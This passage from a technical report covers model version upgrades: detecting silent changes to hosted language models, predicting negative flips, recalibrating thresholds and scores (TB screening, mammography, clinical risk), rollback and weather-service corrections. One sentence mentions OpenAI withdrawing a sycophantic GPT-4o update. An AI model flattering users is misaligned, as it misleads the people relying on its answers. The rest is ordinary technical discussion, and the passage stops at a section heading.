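A recall rate measures how often the software flags women but not whether those flags are correct. It would also rise if more of the women had cancer, so the comparison with a human reader of the same images is useful. The breast-level AUC was 0.98 in both the archive and the shadow run, so the software apparently still ranked cases well. But the shadow run included only 73 cancers found at screening, too few to estimate precisely how many cancers the software would miss at the higher thresholds.

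The disagreement rate between the old and new versions is another early signal. The error rate cannot have changed by more than this rate, but it does not show which version is right when they disagree.

### Has a hosted model changed?

If a provider changes a hosted model without notice, customers have no reason to check for a new bias. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap test for such changes that an outside user can run. It uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens (words or parts of words). Some providers return these for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

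The user sends the letter "x" many times, asks for one token in reply and averages each candidate token's log probability. Suppose the averages for two tokens are −0.10 and −2.40 in one period and −0.16 and −2.00 in the next. The test statistic is the mean of the absolute differences, 0.06 and 0.40, which is 0.23. Log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because servers process different requests together. The user therefore runs a permutation test, which shuffles the replies between the two periods. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give a difference of at least 0.23, the observed difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

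Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Its AUC for telling altered models from the originals was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test based on 100 algebra questions, though the confidence intervals overlap. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with this method and $332 with the algebra questions.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 hosted models from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be stable. The true number of changes may be higher, because the researchers tried to avoid false alarms by counting only very large shifts. They asked four providers about some earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details.

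The test does not show what changed or whether the answers got worse. One suspected change was probably a superficial difference in how the provider converted tokens to text. Only 23% of the models the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities.

Other tests need only the text of the replies. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes B3IT, which uses prompts for which two or more next tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change to the model can alter the reply. The user has to find such prompts separately for each hosted model, so the paper instead proposes a fixed set of prompts for all models, with an always-valid test for continuous monitoring. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to minimise the combined probability of a false alarm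 and a missed change while keeping the cost low. After an alarm from any of these tests, the user can start a new track record from that date and has reason to check the model's answers.

### Predicting which answers got worse

If a team knew which answers were likely to be negative flips, it could send those cases to a person or back to the old version. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that identify them without waiting for outcomes. They studied six upgrades of open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks. The sixth upgrade, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, was such a large improvement that they treated it separately. For the other five, the new version's confidence gave these results:

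| Benchmark | Negative flips, as a share of old correct answers | AUC, cases the old version got right | AUC, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 25–29% | 0.82–0.85 | 0.59–0.63 |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 29–47% | 0.66–0.75 | 0.54–0.60 |
| GSM8K (simpler maths) | 3–24% | 0.62–0.78 | 0.57–0.76 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 5–55% | 0.57–0.68 | 0.51–0.63 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10–25% | 0.61–0.81 | 0.55–0.79 |
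| MBPP (programming) | 10–14% | 0.62–0.81 | 0.57–0.61 |

The last column matters most in practice, because a team without outcomes does not know which cases the old version got right. On MMLU-Pro, the AUC falls from above 0.8 to about 0.6. Low confidence can identify cases that the new version gets wrong, but the old version got many of them wrong too, so they are not negative flips.

Sheng and Lu also tried signals that compare the two versions. One is likelihood drift, which is how much more probable the new version's answer is under the new version than under the old one. On MATH, adding it to confidence raised the AUC by 0.055 to 0.079 for three upgrades and made almost no difference for the other two. On the programming tests, it improved predictions for most upgrades but made them worse for others. No signal worked best for every task and upgrade, and combining several rarely did better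 than using the best one alone.

The researchers then sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old version in three of the upgrades. Only the HumanEval test gave a clear net gain, with accuracy rising by 1.8 points, or about three of the 164 problems. In the other two tests, the signal that compared versions also repaired some negative flips, but using it would have lost at least as many answers that only the new version got right. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so even the HumanEval gain may not hold up on new cases.

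This evidence only weakly supports automatic fallback. The signals might still help a team decide which cases to audit first, since an audit does not discard the new version's correct answers. Most of the signals require access to a model's internal calculations. Sheng and Lu tested only small models without extended reasoning, so the results may differ for today's leading systems.

### Recalibrating without outcomes

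A shift in scores can sometimes be enough to recalibrate a system before any outcomes arrive. Ziegler and Czyż (2019), in *Unsupervised Recalibration*, work backwards from the scores to the share of actual positives. Suppose that, in earlier tests with known outcomes, a system answered yes to 80% of actual positives and 10% of actual negatives. If it now answers yes to 24% of cases, the share of positives, s, must satisfy

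0.80s + 0.10(1 − s) = 0.24,

so s is 20%. With more than two score ranges, the method looks for the share that best fits the whole distribution.

It then adjusts each stated probability. For example, a stated probability of 60% equals odds of 1.5. If half of the test cases were positive, the overall odds of a positive case have fallen from 1 to 0.25, so the adjusted odds are 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, or a probability of 27%.

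Averaging the predicted probabilities would understate such a shift. Ziegler and Czyż applied an image classifier, calibrated on equal numbers of beetles and butterflies, to a collection with 11% beetles. The average predicted probability of "beetle" was between 23% and 27%, depending on image size, while their method estimated the share at no more than 17%. On the smallest images, the adjustment raised accuracy from 82.6% to 89.3%. But the adjustment favours the common class, so in cancer screening, where cancer is the rare class, it could cause the system to miss more cancers.

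The method assumes that the scores within each class keep the same distribution and only the sizes of the classes change. For example, butterflies should look the same in a meadow and a forest, even if they are more common in one of them. An upgrade usually breaks this assumption because the new version scores the same cases differently.

Suppose the share of positives stays at 20%, but a new version answers yes to 90% of positives and 15% of negatives, and so to 30% of all cases. With the old version's rates, the method would estimate that 29% of cases are positive and raise the stated probabilities, worsening the new version's bias toward yes. With the new version's rates, it gives the correct 20%. The team therefore has to measure these rates again after every upgrade, on cases with known outcomes. New scanners that raise the scores of healthy women would cause the same error.

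Ziegler and Czyż also warn against separate adjustments for subgroups if the system is already biased for or against them, because the adjustment would increase that bias.

### When a warning changes the outcome

A correct warning can lead people to prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a hospital's software correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of a serious complication. Staff treat all of them, the treatment halves the risk, and 20 have the complication instead of 40. In the records, the software seems to have overstated the risk by a factor of two.

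If the hospital recalibrates the software to these outcomes, its risk estimate for similar patients will be 20%. That is below a warning threshold of 30%, so staff will no longer treat them, and 40 in 100 will have the complication. The software will then appear to understate the risk.

A warning can also make a wrong prediction look right. If the software gives some patients a poor prognosis and doctors then withdraw treatment, more of those patients will die, whether or not the prognosis was correct.

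This problem can bias a parallel run against the version that guides decisions. Suppose the old version alone flags 100 patients and the new version alone flags another 100, and both groups have a true risk of 40%. Staff see only the old version's warnings, so they treat only the first group, which halves its risk. That group then has 20 complications and the other has 40. The new version looks twice as accurate, although the two are equally good. If the hospital switches to the new version and runs the old one silently, the old one will look better.

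Hospitals can avoid the problem by choosing an outcome that treatment cannot change. For example, a biopsy taken before treatment shows whether a tumour was present. A blood test taken when the warning appears may serve the same purpose for other conditions, but there may be no such measurement for a prediction about the coming month.

Otherwise, the hospital can record who received treatment and estimate what would have happened without it. If everyone in a group received a treatment that halves the risk, an observed rate of 20% implies an untreated rate of 40%. If only half received it, and their initial risk was the same as that of the others, the observed rate would be 30%. These estimates can be wrong because staff tend to treat the sickest patients first, and because the treatment may work better or worse for those patients than it did in trials.

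Withholding a random share of warnings requires fewer assumptions. If the hospital withholds 100 of 1,000 warnings and 40 of those patients have the complication, the estimated risk without a warning is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 50%. But about 20 of the 40 would have avoided the complication if staff had received the warning and treated them. Withholding warnings may be acceptable when nobody knows whether they help, or for fraud checks with small sums at stake. When the treatment is known to work, the hospital should not withhold warnings just to measure the software's calibration.

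## How is a new version recalibrated, and when is that the wrong remedy?

The company Lunit sells software that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis (TB). Codlin, Vo and colleagues ran an older and a newer version on X-rays of 2,708 people from a screening programme in Ho Chi Minh City, Viet Nam (*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, 2025). Sputum tests had found TB in 280 of these people.

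The newer version ranked people slightly better, with an AUC of 0.78 instead of 0.76, but it also gave much higher scores. The median rose from 0.35 to 0.61. With the old threshold of 0.217, the newer version flagged more than three-quarters of the people who did not have TB:

| Version and threshold | TB cases flagged (of 280) | False positives (of 2,428) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
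| Old version, 0.217 | 253 | 1,315 | 90.4% | 45.8% |
| New version, 0.217 | 270 | 1,868 | 96.4% | 23.1% |
| New version, 0.480 | 253 | 1,380 | 90.4% | 43.2% |

Specificity is the share of people without TB whom the software does not flag. A programme that upgraded and kept its old threshold would need 570 more sputum tests to find 17 more cases. That is about 34 tests for each extra case, compared with about six per case under the old version. Some programmes might accept the extra testing, but only if their laboratories could handle 36% more tests.

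With a threshold of 0.480, the new version finds as many cases as the old one and raises slightly more false alarms, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.148). The better AUC therefore brought no visible benefit at this setting. Most of the improvement came at thresholds where the software would miss at least a quarter of TB cases, and screening programmes rarely use those thresholds.

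Codlin and colleagues chose the new threshold to match the old sensitivity on the same 280 people, so the 90.4% (95% interval 86% to 94%) is not an independent result. The sample is also unusual, because the programme tested the sputum of only 3,231 of the 30,135 people it screened, mostly those whose X-rays a radiologist had found suspicious. Codlin and colleagues warn that such a sample cannot provide the best threshold for a real programme.

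### Corrections from simple to complex

Recalibration adjusts a version's scores or thresholds to fit outcomes, without retraining it. In the formulas below, p is the stated probability and p′ the corrected one:

| Correction | Formula | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | act if the score exceeds t′ | Too many or too few actions |
| Intercept only | logit(p′) = a + logit(p) | Risks that are all too high or all too low |
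| Intercept and slope | logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p) | The same, plus risks that are too extreme or too cautious |
| Temperature scaling | p′ₖ = pₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T), for option k | Too much or too little confidence in the chosen option |
| Isotonic regression | p′ = the best-fitting function of p that never falls | A curved relation between stated and actual risk |
| Separate corrections by group | any of the above, fitted in each group | Errors that differ between groups |

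If people use only the system's yes/no answers, a new threshold is usually enough. The intercept, slope and isotonic corrections never reverse the order of two cases, so they have the same effect on a yes/no decision as moving the threshold. Setting a threshold requires many cases that are actually positive. With 280, as in Viet Nam, a team can estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within about 3.5 percentage points. Where 1% of people have the disease, the team would need to test about 28,000 people to find that many.

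#### Intercept and slope

The intercept-only correction adds the same amount to the log-odds of every case. Suppose that all stated risks are near 10% but 14% of patients have the event. The correction is then

a = logit(0.14) − logit(0.10) = −1.82 + 2.20 = 0.38,

which multiplies the odds by about 1.47. A stated 10% becomes 14%, and a stated 50% becomes about 59%. The second figure is an extrapolation, because no patient with a stated risk near 50% contributed to the estimate.

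When stated risks vary, this subtraction gives only an approximate value for a. If half the patients have a stated risk of 2% and half 18%, the average is still 10%, but a must be about 0.42 to raise it to 14%. A logistic regression with the slope held at 1 finds the exact value.

Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein (2026), in *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough*, give the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting an error in the average risk. When all stated risks are close to p, it is

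n = 7.85 × p(1 − p) / (average error)².

For a 4-point error at a stated risk of 10%, this gives about 440 cases. Estimating the correction precisely takes more cases than that. With 440, the 95% interval for *a* runs from about 0.11 to 0.65, so a stated 50% could be corrected to anywhere from 53% to 66%.

*ARMD-Predict* (2026), a study of models that predict antibiotic resistance before laboratory cultures are ready, adjusts for hospitals whose resistance rate differs from the training rate by adding logit(local rate) − logit(training rate) to each patient's log-odds. This method needs only the two rates, but it cannot correct bias introduced by an upgrade. The share of actual positives is the same just before and just after the switch, so the formula gives a shift of zero however much the new version inflates its scores.

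Adding a slope corrects predicted risks that are too extreme. With an intercept of a = −0.5 and a slope of b = 0.7, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 74%, 50% becomes 38% and 10% becomes 12%. The intercept and slope must come from the same regression, because an intercept estimated with the slope held at 1 will be wrong when combined with another slope. According to *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, adjusting the intercept alone is usually not enough for a model developed on a small sample, since such a model has probably overfitted.

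Estimating a slope requires cases whose stated risks vary, and it usually requires many cases. With intensive-care data on a few thousand patients, Ebrahim and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect an average error of about 2 percentage points, but only slope errors of at least 0.14 to 0.31.

#### Temperature and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling suits systems that choose among several options. If a model gives three options 80%, 15% and 5%, scaling with a temperature T of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives 59%, 26% and 15%. The top option does not change. With only two options, temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds by a slope of 1/T and has an intercept of zero, so 50% stays at 50%. It therefore cannot correct a system that answers yes too often at a 50% threshold.

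*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) tests these methods on Laya, a model that picks one of several options for a text, such as the category of a support ticket. On questions with 12 options, Laya's average confidence was 95% and its accuracy was 72%. With three to five options, its average confidence was 63% and its accuracy was 69%. A language model wrote and labelled all 1,065 test texts, so the exact figures may not apply to real texts.

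Using a single temperature for all questions made calibration worse. The 12-option questions needed T = 4.20, which lowers confidence, while the questions with three to five options needed T = 0.75, which raises it. The compromise, T = 2.43, increased the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten ranges of confidence) from 7.3 to 17.3 percentage points. With a separate temperature for each type of question, the error fell to 3.9 points.

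Isotonic regression sorts cases by score and finds the rising step function that best fits the outcomes. Suppose four equal groups of cases, in order of stated risk, have event rates of 5%, 12%, 10% and 30%. Because the third rate is lower than the second, the method merges those two groups and assigns both 11%. It can fit any rising curve, but it also fits chance variation in the data.

In Khan and Misri's test, isotonic regression had no error on the cases used to fit it, but an average error of 10.8 points per question type on other cases. In a group with only 25 cases, it turned every confidence into exactly 0% or 100%. It needed about 80 labelled cases per question type to cut the original error of 14.3 points by about a third. Temperature scaling needed 10. Platt scaling, which fits an intercept and slope, needed 20, and it did best with 40 or more.

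Any of these methods can fail. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease models, isotonic regression cut one classifier's calibration error from 34.5 to 2.2 points, but Platt scaling raised another's from 3.1 to 30.7. The paper suggests that the second classifier's scores did not rise steadily with the risk, but that is hard to reconcile with an original error of only 3.1 points. For a third classifier, both methods did worse than no correction.

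#### Separate corrections by group

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran mammography software on 22,673 examinations from three makes of machine. With a single threshold, the software flagged 23.5% of the images from Siemens machines but only 5.0% of those from Philips machines. With a separate threshold for each make, it flagged 12.7% of all images, down from 18.6%, and caught 101 of the 115 cancers found at screening, up from 99.

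With the new thresholds, the software still missed 8 of the 33 screening cancers on Philips images, and Blum and colleagues suggest that it may not be usable with some machines. The results may also overstate how well the thresholds work, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same images, which included only 35 cancers from Philips machines.

Any scores can be recalibrated separately for each group. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) fits a separate intercept and slope for each diagnosis. The main drawback is that every group needs enough cases of its own. The gain can also be small. In *Beyond overall accuracy*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe TB screening data from Uganda in which separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity from 75.0% to only 76.9% at the same specificity. They recommend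 the least complex strategy that improves the programme's results.

### Choosing a correction and testing it

Simple corrections have fewer numbers to estimate, so chance variation in the data distorts them less. One rule from Feng's lecture is to compare the candidate corrections on held-out cases and choose the simplest one whose error is within about one standard error of the best. Suppose the Brier score is 0.110 without any correction, 0.102 with a new intercept, 0.101 with a new intercept and slope, and 0.100 with isotonic regression, and the standard error is 0.003. The team should then change only the intercept.

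Ebrahim and colleagues propose a test that also shows what kind of correction a model needs. A team splits its cases at random into two halves. On the first half, it tests separately for a wrong overall level, a wrong slope, a curved relation, and errors among patients with the same score. It then makes the smallest update that corrects the faults it found and tests the updated model on the second half. In simulations with 1,000 cases, the tests identified the right update 83% of the time.

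A developer's report that the new version is calibrated on its own training data cannot replace this test. Ebrahim and colleagues point out that a standard logistic regression always has a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 on the data used to fit it, even if the model is wrong.

Test data used to select the best of several corrections can no longer give an unbiased estimate of that correction's error. *ARMD-Predict* chose between candidate corrections by their error on the test set and then reported that same error, which the paper calls optimistic. The team should either keep a third set of cases for the final test or repeat the whole selection within each training fold.

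A threshold that just meets a target on the labelled cases will often miss it on new ones. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) studied five open models that answer questions about medical images, looking for confidence thresholds that would limit errors among accepted answers to 20%. When thresholds just met this limit on the labelled questions, the error rate on new questions exceeded it in 14 of 36 tests. With a statistical safety margin, the error rate exceeded the limit in 1 of 20 tests, but the margin makes the system accept fewer answers.

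Even a model that passes a test on fresh cases can be poorly calibrated. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) simulated a rule that recalibrates models that fail a first test and flags those that then fail a second. Only about half of the unflagged models (47% to 52%) were adequately calibrated. Tests can also point to more correction than is useful. In the multinomial study, a series of significance tests indicated a complete refit, which made little difference to performance. A team should therefore check how large the remaining error could be and whether it would change decisions near the threshold.

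### An error that no rescaling can repair

Suppose a new version gives 1,000 patients a stated risk of 10%, and 140 of them have the event. The version fails to read a blood test from one laboratory, which serves 250 of these patients. Their true risk is 26%, while the other 750 are at 10%. The intercept correction from the earlier example would raise every stated risk to 14%. The predicted total would then match the 140 events, but the stated risk would be 12 points too low for the 250 and 4 points too high for everyone else.

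No function of the score can separate the two groups, because all 1,000 patients have the same score. If doctors treat patients above 20% risk, they will treat none of the 250, and if they lower the threshold below 14%, they will treat all 1,000. The calibration curve doesn't show the problem, because exactly 14% of patients with a stated risk of 14% have the event.

To repair this error, the system has to use information other than the score. Feng gives a formula that works even if the original model is a black box:

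logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p) + c × x,

where x is 1 for patients of that laboratory and 0 for others. In this example, a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1.15 give the right risk for both groups. But the team first has to discover that the laboratory matters. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) searches for groups whose performance has fallen by an unusually large amount. If the blood test carries useful information about individual patients, the better repair is to make the new version read it again.

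Ebrahim and colleagues found a real error of this kind in SUPPORT, a dataset of seriously ill patients from five American medical centres. They developed a model on patients with acute conditions, such as respiratory failure, and applied it to patients with chronic ones, such as heart failure or cancer. The model predicted that 40.0% would die in hospital, but only 10.4% did. Tests on half of the chronic patients indicated that the model needed a new intercept. With this correction, the calibration curve for the other half was close to ideal, but patients with the same score still differed in risk in ways that the model did not capture (p = 0.001).

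Common calibration tests can overlook such errors. In simulations, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups patients by predicted risk, detected them in 46% to 58% of datasets. The tests by Ebrahim and colleagues, which also use patients' characteristics, detected them in at least 96%.

Recalibration cannot improve how well a system separates positives from negatives. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), recalibrating an attack detector kept its false-alarm rate low on later data, but the detector found only two of six attacks. Retraining did not solve the problem either.

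### Reusing an old correction

To test how well a correction carries over to new data, Khan and Misri fitted the temperatures on six of their seven sets of texts and applied them to the seventh, leaving out each set in turn. The average error per question type fell from 14.3 to 9.9 points, compared with 7.3 when they split all the texts at random. The correction made calibration worse on two of the seven sets.

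The kidney disease study reports a much larger failure. When the researchers applied the corrected models to a second dataset, the calibration error rose by 67 to 75 percentage points. This was an extreme test, because the share of patients with the disease differed by 39 percentage points between the two datasets and the researchers had to fill in seven missing inputs with typical values from the first.

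A new version can need the opposite correction from the old one. Khan and Misri also examined 30 retrained versions of Laya. On questions with three to five options, the released version's confidence had to be raised (T = 0.75), while the retrained versions' confidence had to be lowered (T = 1.03 to 2.08). Reusing the old correction would have made all the retrained versions more overconfident. On 12-option questions, the released version needed T = 4.20, while most retrained versions needed almost no correction.

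A team should also check that the software applies the correction. Laya's settings file contains a temperature of 0.1006 for 12-option questions, but the program replaces any value below 0.5 with 0.5. Khan and Misri had to compare the settings with the source code to discover this.

Until outcomes for the new version arrive, a team can run both versions on the same recent cases and choose the new threshold that flags as many cases as the old version did. In Viet Nam, the old version flagged 1,568 people, while the new version flagged 1,633 at a threshold of 0.480. A slightly higher threshold would have matched the old total and been close to the one Codlin and colleagues found using outcomes. This method prevents a sudden rise in workload, but it preserves any tendency of the old version to flag too many or too few people overall, and it may flag too many people in one group and too few in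 another. Weather services instead shorten the wait for new data by blending data from both versions.

### Language models that give no scores

Many language models answer in words and provide no probability to recalibrate. A team can ask the model to rate its own confidence, but these ratings may be poor. In tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, five open models rated their confidence in their answers about medical images from 0 to 100, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 30 to 47 percentage points. A team can also ask the same yes-or-no question several times and use the share of yes answers as a score. This takes more compute and does not help when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

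#### Revised prompts

If the new version answers yes too often, the team can instruct it to answer yes only when the text contains explicit evidence. But the team can't directly set the size of the change, as it can with an intercept. The instruction may have no effect on some cases and reverse correct answers in others. It is also another version change, so it needs its own paired test.

Trying many prompts on the same cases and picking the best one exaggerates its benefit. Suppose ten prompts are all 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated. On 200 test cases, the best of the ten will typically appear to be about 93% accurate by chance. In practice the errors overlap, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but the chosen prompt still needs a test on fresh cases.

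A revised prompt may need revising again after the next upgrade. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) used one procedure with three successive Llama releases and compared the results with surveys of real people. The two older releases got the direction of a relationship right for 13 of 14 pairs of questions, and the newest for 10. With so few pairs, the drop could be chance, but the result gives no reason to assume that a procedure will keep working after an upgrade.

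#### Adjusted totals

If the team needs only a total, such as the share of complaints that mention a safety problem, it can correct the total and leave the individual answers alone. Solving the equation from the discussion of recalibration without outcomes for the share of actual positives gives

true share = (share of yes answers − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the 1,000-case example, the new version answers yes to 36% of cases, including 10% of actual negatives (70 of 700) and 96.7% of actual positives (290 of 300). The corrected share of positives is (0.36 − 0.10)/(0.967 − 0.10), or 30%, which matches the actual share.

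As before, the correction must use the new version's error rates. The old version's rates (7.1% and 83.3%) would give about 38%, which is worse than no correction.

The team also has to allow for uncertainty in the error rates. If it estimates them from 700 negatives and 300 positives, this uncertainty alone gives the corrected share a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The uncertainty grows as the model's rates of yes answers for positives and negatives get closer together. If a model answers yes to 60% of positives and 40% of negatives, the formula divides by 0.2, so any error in the share of yes answers becomes five times as large in the corrected share.

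### Should the team find the cause first?

*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) argues that teams should find out why a model is miscalibrated before they adjust it. In its example, a cancer model from Hospital A is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals examine tissue samples differently. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, a correction based on Hospital B's past patients will be wrong after the change, when the original model would have been right.

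In one real case, a prostate cancer model underestimated risk at several hospitals, possibly because of how those hospitals recorded family history. The trial that supplied the model's data recorded it for every participant. Hospitals tend to record only serious cases, so a recorded family history indicates a higher risk there. Raising the model's intercept would increase the predicted risk for every man, including those without a family history.

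In another case, two models of dementia risk still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after researchers refitted the intercept. The researchers attributed these errors to the patients' age, because the models were developed on a younger group in which weight and cholesterol were related differently to dementia.

The argument against recalibrating after an upgrade is strongest when several things changed at once or an input may be faulty. In the blood-test example, recalibration would have hidden the fault. Once somebody repaired the connection to the laboratory, the recalibrated system would have overstated everyone's risk. As described earlier, automatic recalibration can also wrongly adjust for the benefit of treatment as if it were an error in the model.

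The argument is weaker when a paired test has already shown that the upgrade caused the shift. Codlin and colleagues did not know why Lunit's scores had risen, but they found that the same X-rays scored higher after the upgrade and that a new threshold restored the old balance. They call on developers to explain such changes. A programme that kept the old threshold while waiting for an explanation would have had 553 more false alarms for every 2,708 people like those in the study.

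Nobody seems to have compared teams that look for the cause first with teams that recalibrate at once. Swaminathan and colleagues found their examples by searching for studies that discussed causes, and many of the explanations are plausible but untested. They also accept that an investigation takes expertise and good data, and that recalibration is often right once the cause is clear. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) also favors finding the cause first, but supports this by argument, likening a standard fix to treatment without a diagnosis.

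Some evidence supports routine recalibration. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every regular updating strategy performed better than not updating the model. When updates were most frequent and used the latest data, simple recalibration did better than refitting the model. These results concern average performance, so they do not show whether recalibration hid repairable faults.

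Automatic correction also has limits when a model has declined badly. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared several automatic methods on data streams with changing conditions. Recalibration alone did well compared with most methods that retrain the model. But after one damaging change, even the best method fell short of its promised reliability in 37% of later periods. The paper concludes that a person should decide what to do about the model after a decline this large.

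A reasonable compromise is to limit the harm at once and investigate afterwards. The team can set a temporary threshold or return to the old version, record the reason, and set a deadline for reviewing the decision. Without a deadline, a temporary correction is likely to stay in place after the fault is gone.

### Rolling back, retraining or using both versions

Rolling back to the old version is often the quickest remedy, and OpenAI used it to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But a rollback also brings back the old version's mistakes. In the 1,000-case example, it would remove the 60 excess yes answers but raise total errors from 80 to 100. In Viet Nam, a programme aiming for 90% sensitivity would have had no measurable loss from keeping the old version. It might, however, have given up a benefit for older men with a history of TB, among whom the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.72 with the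 new version.

A rollback works only if the old version still runs and its inputs have not changed. Chen and colleagues advise TB programmes to lock the software version, test updates in shadow mode and prepare a rollback plan. A customer of a hosted model may not be able to roll back, because the provider can withdraw the old version. If a change in the cases caused the bias, the old version may be biased too.

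#### Retraining

Retraining can repair errors that recalibration cannot, such as a wrong ranking or a neglected input. But it needs more data and produces another version with its own flips. Ebrahim and colleagues had only about 225 deaths to learn from when they refitted their SUPPORT model on the chronic patients. The refitted model still failed the test for errors among patients with the same score, probably in part because its new coefficients were imprecise.

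Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared two ways to use a limited number of labelled cases. A team can use all of them to set a threshold, or use half to retrain the component that estimates confidence and half to set its threshold. With 500 labelled questions, using all of them to set the threshold let one model answer 48.7% of questions without review at an error limit of 20%. Using half for retraining reduced this to 5.1%.

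With 1,000 labelled questions and all five models taken together, retraining did better, raising the share from 6.8% to 37.6%. On a harder set of pathology questions, no threshold met the limit without retraining, but retraining with 2,500 labels made it possible to accept 11.4% of the answers. Retraining is therefore most useful when the existing scores rank cases badly and there are many labels. None of these tests involved an upgrade, but a team faces the same choice after one.

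#### Sending some cases to the old version

The tests by Sheng and Lu gave little support for predicting which individual answers an upgrade had broken. Sending a whole group of cases back to the old version is easier if the team knows that the new version is worse for that group. Suppose the new version has an error rate of 8% overall but 20% in a group that makes up a tenth of cases, and the old version had an error rate of 10% in that group. If the old version handles this group, the overall error rate falls to 7%, but the team then has to maintain two versions, each with its own threshold and track record.

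A person can also review every case on which the versions disagree. In the 1,000-case example, the versions disagree on between 60 and 180 cases. If they disagree on 60, a reviewer who is always right would correct only 20 of the new version's 80 errors, because both versions make the other 60. If they disagree on 180, they share no errors, so the reviewer would correct all 80. This method works only if the organisation keeps running both versions.

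#### Preserving old correct answers

Developers can also try to prevent new errors before release, for example with the training penalty that Srivastava and colleagues tested. Amazon Science's *Preventing updated NLP models from backsliding on particular tasks* describes a method for parsers, which turn a sentence into a diagram of its grammar or meaning. The new model produces several candidate diagrams, the old model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

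A method from Amazon Science reduced the share of the new model's errors that were negative flips by 58% on average. An ensemble, which combines several models, reduced it by 28%, and distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one, reduced it by 3%. The company reports no loss of accuracy, but it tested the method only on parsing, and the method requires the old model to keep running.

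Reducing negative flips does not necessarily reduce bias. If the two versions in the 1,000-case example share no errors, the upgrade creates 70 new false positives and 10 new false negatives. A method that prevented half of each would leave 35 and 5, so the new errors would still be biased toward yes. Preserving the old version's correct answers also does not fix errors that both versions make.

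## How do weather services keep corrections valid when the model changes?

Since the early 1970s, weather services have corrected their models' output with formulas fitted to past errors. They upgrade the models often, and any upgrade can make those formulas wrong. They learn the outcome of most forecasts within days, because thermometers and rain gauges record the weather whatever the forecast was.

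Most of the models in this history calculate the weather from the laws of physics rather than learning it from data. The same difficulty with corrections arises for both kinds of model, and a leading European forecasting centre now runs a machine-learned model as well.

### Model output statistics

The usual correction, model output statistics (MOS), is a regression of observations on model output. For one station and one lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), an analyst pairs past forecasts with the temperatures that followed and fits a line. Suppose the result, in °C, is

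corrected temperature = 3 + 0.9 × forecast temperature.

The model has been too cold here. When it forecast 10°C, the temperature averaged 12°C, so the formula adds 2 degrees.

Now suppose an upgrade removes the cold bias and also reduces the random part of the error from 2.0 to 1.8 degrees. If the service keeps the old formula, it will add 2 degrees to forecasts that were already right on average. The typical error is the square root of (bias² + random error²), which gives these values for forecasts near 10°C:

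| | Uncorrected | With the old formula |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| New model | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The model has improved, but the forecast that the public sees has become worse.

The US National Weather Service checked for this effect before it upgraded its global model in spring 2001, by running the new version in parallel for March and applying the existing MOS equations to the output (Erickson, Dallavalle and Carroll, *The New AVN/MRF MOS Development and Model Changes*). At most lead times, the corrected forecasts of daily highs and lows were about 2°F colder than before. The model's developers then found an error in how the new version handled sunlight reflected from snow, which explained part of the shift. Refitting the equations at once would have hidden that error.

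In a rerun of February after the repair, the average error still shifted from about 1°F too warm to 0.5°F too cold. A third test, from mid-April to mid-May, again pointed to a cool bias and some loss of accuracy. The service installed the upgrade on 16 May anyway, because it removed false alarms for tropical storms.

In June 2006, the service made a larger change, replacing its North American model with a different one. Antolik and Baker report in *On the Ability to Develop MOS Guidance with Short Dependent Samples* that applying the old equations to the new model made temperature forecasts up to 25% less accurate at the shortest lead times. Rain probabilities were at most about 5% worse. The temperature equations were specific to each station, while the rain equations pooled data from many similar stations and so depended less on local details of the model. Dewpoint forecasts became less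 biased, possibly by luck.

The service at first kept a version of the old model running just to feed the old equations. This protected the forecasts but used computing time, and forecasters could not see the model output behind the corrected numbers. The service began using new equations in December 2008, two and a half years after the change.

### Running the new model on past dates

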